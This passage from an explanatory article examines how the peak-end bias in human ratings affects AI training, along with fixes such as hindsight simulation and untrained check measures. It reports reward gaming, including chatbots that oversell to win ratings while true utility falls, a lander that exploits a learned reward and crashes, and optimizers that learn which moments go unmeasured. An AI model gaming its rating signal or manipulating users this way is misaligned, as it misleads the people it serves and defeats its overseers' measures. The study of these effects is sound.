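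Replay also works better for rating robots than for rating patients' experiences, because a video of a lander contains nearly everything a rater needs, while a video of a colonoscopy doesn't show how much pain the patient felt. Replay is also slow, and Moon and colleagues estimate that labelling a recorded session takes about twice as long as the session, because people have to go through it again.

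Their own solution is to predict where a player's feelings changed sharply, ask only about those stretches and fill in the rest by interpolation. In a study with 25 people, this reduced labeling effort and made participants more confident in their labels, without lowering label quality. The method may save time in research, but it would be a poor safeguard because it uses the peak-end rule to select the moments that matter, and an optimizer could learn which moments players are never asked about.

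### Correcting for the bias

Another approach is to accept biased ratings and undo the bias afterwards. Suppose a developer believes that guests use the mixed score from the three evenings, with 60% of the weight on the average and 20% each on the peak and the end. If the developer also knows how the best and last moments felt, the average follows:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{rating} - 0.2 \times \text{peak} - 0.2 \times \text{end}}{0.6}$$

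Evening C's rating of 6.22 becomes $(6.22 - 2 - 2)/0.6 = 3.7$, which is correct.

Now suppose that the guest simply averages the moments, and so rates the evening 3.7. The same formula gives $(3.7 - 4)/0.6 = -0.5$, so a mildly pleasant evening counts as an unpleasant one. Worse, if the host lowers the last moment from 10 to 9, the guest's rating falls to 3.6 but the corrected figure rises to 0, so a system trained to maximize that figure would learn to make good endings worse.

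Getting the weights right is hard, because they differ between good and bad feelings and probably between people. They may also change as a rater works. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether shifts in a rater's state during a session could distort the labels and, through them, the trained model, and it proposes a way to audit for this. The formula also requires momentary ratings of the peak and the end. A developer with enough momentary ratings could average them instead of using the correction.

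Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 occasions on which 120 people interrupted a robot arm to correct it. They tested two assumptions about how good the robot's behaviour had seemed before each interruption: that it got steadily worse, or, inspired by the peak-end rule, that it improved to a peak and then dropped. The simpler assumption, steady decline, did better. In the comparison used to choose the settings, its predictions of how long a person would wait before stepping in were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak, and it was also better at identifying the person's goal.

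This doesn't count against the peak-end rule, which describes how people sum up an episode afterwards, not how their opinion changes while they watch. But it is a warning that a well-known bias can be the wrong one to build into a model. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet controlled a robot using what their models learned.

*Human irrationality* (2021) examined programs that infer what simulated people want from their behavior. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes sensible planning will infer that they like the small reward nearly as much as the larger one, or more.

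Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case even a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their worst case is contrived, however, because the error falls on exactly the actions that the program happens to observe. They also proved that, if a person's choices respond to rewards in a suitably regular way,

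$$\text{expected squared error in reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that measures this regularity. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. Their simulations, and data from people playing a lunar-landing game, fitted the optimistic result. So an imperfect model of memory could still be worth having, provided that it is roughly right about the kind of bias. None of these tests involved the peak-end rule.

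### Asking after the consequences

A customer who has just been told that a television has every feature they wanted will probably give the sales chatbot a good rating. The rating depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot has just influenced. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this influence by showing raters what happened next.

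Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided whether to buy. The simulated customer compared this service with another only after the model had worked out whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers trained the chatbot on these comparisons. The simulation can be imperfect because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling. Most of the benefit remained when a smaller model simulated the outcomes less accurately.

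To check the result, Liang and colleagues calculated a "true utility" that they did not use in training. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,250 when \$1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight.

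| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, people liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have distinguished between them. The shoppers were choosing imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, but the difference is large.

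Rating an experience in hindsight corrects for not knowing the outcome, but not for the way people sum up an experience, because the later rating is still a single retrospective judgement. Learning the outcome may even become the new ending and dominate the rating. That is appropriate for a television, which should be judged by whether it does its job. A later rating doesn't help with evening C, because no later discovery would reveal that the middle was dull.

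Asking people later also reveals harm only if they recognize it. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted could report the harm. But Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs, some of whom had ended relationships as a result, still believed them, so asking later would catch little of that harm.

### Keeping one measure out of training

The remaining method leaves the rating as it is and checks it against a measure the optimizer has never been rewarded for improving. The table shows four versions of an invented service, each with ten moments. Guests use the mixed score, and the company trains on that score. At random moments, the company also asks a random sample of guests how they feel, and it never trains on the answers.

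| Version | First nine moments | Last moment | Retrospective rating (trained) | Momentary average (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 each | 8 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.5 each | 9 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5 each | 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

The rating rises with every version. Version 2 is a real improvement, and both measures go up. In later versions, the company makes the ending better by making the evening worse, and only the last column shows the decline. With 1,000 answers per version, a drop of 0.3 or 0.4 would be too large to be due to chance.

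Researchers have seen this pattern with other measures. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated customers, the average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Bewley and Lecue saw it with a single human rater. After the rater stopped giving feedback, their lander still scored well on the reward it had learned but did worse on the task's original score. The learned reward was high near the ground at any speed, so the lander crashed. Spreading the same amount of feedback over more of the training solved the problem.

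A gap between two measures is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation. A harder course might lower students' momentary ratings and raise their final ones because they learned more. The check also becomes less reliable the more it is used. A company that tries fifty versions and releases the one with the best momentary average has started to optimize that measure too. Meta's limited use of predicted thumbs-ups reduces the optimization pressure on that signal but doesn't remove it.

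### How far the testing has gone

Hindsight simulation has had the fullest test, since Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with it and then had real people use them. It improved the honesty of the chatbots' advice rather than how a conversation felt. Nobody in the research described here has trained a system on randomly timed momentary ratings, or used such ratings to check a system trained on retrospective ratings.

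Part of the reason may be that researchers often test their methods on simulated raters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors. A simulated rater that adds up rewards perfectly will never show a peak-end effect, so a method can pass such a test and still fail with people.
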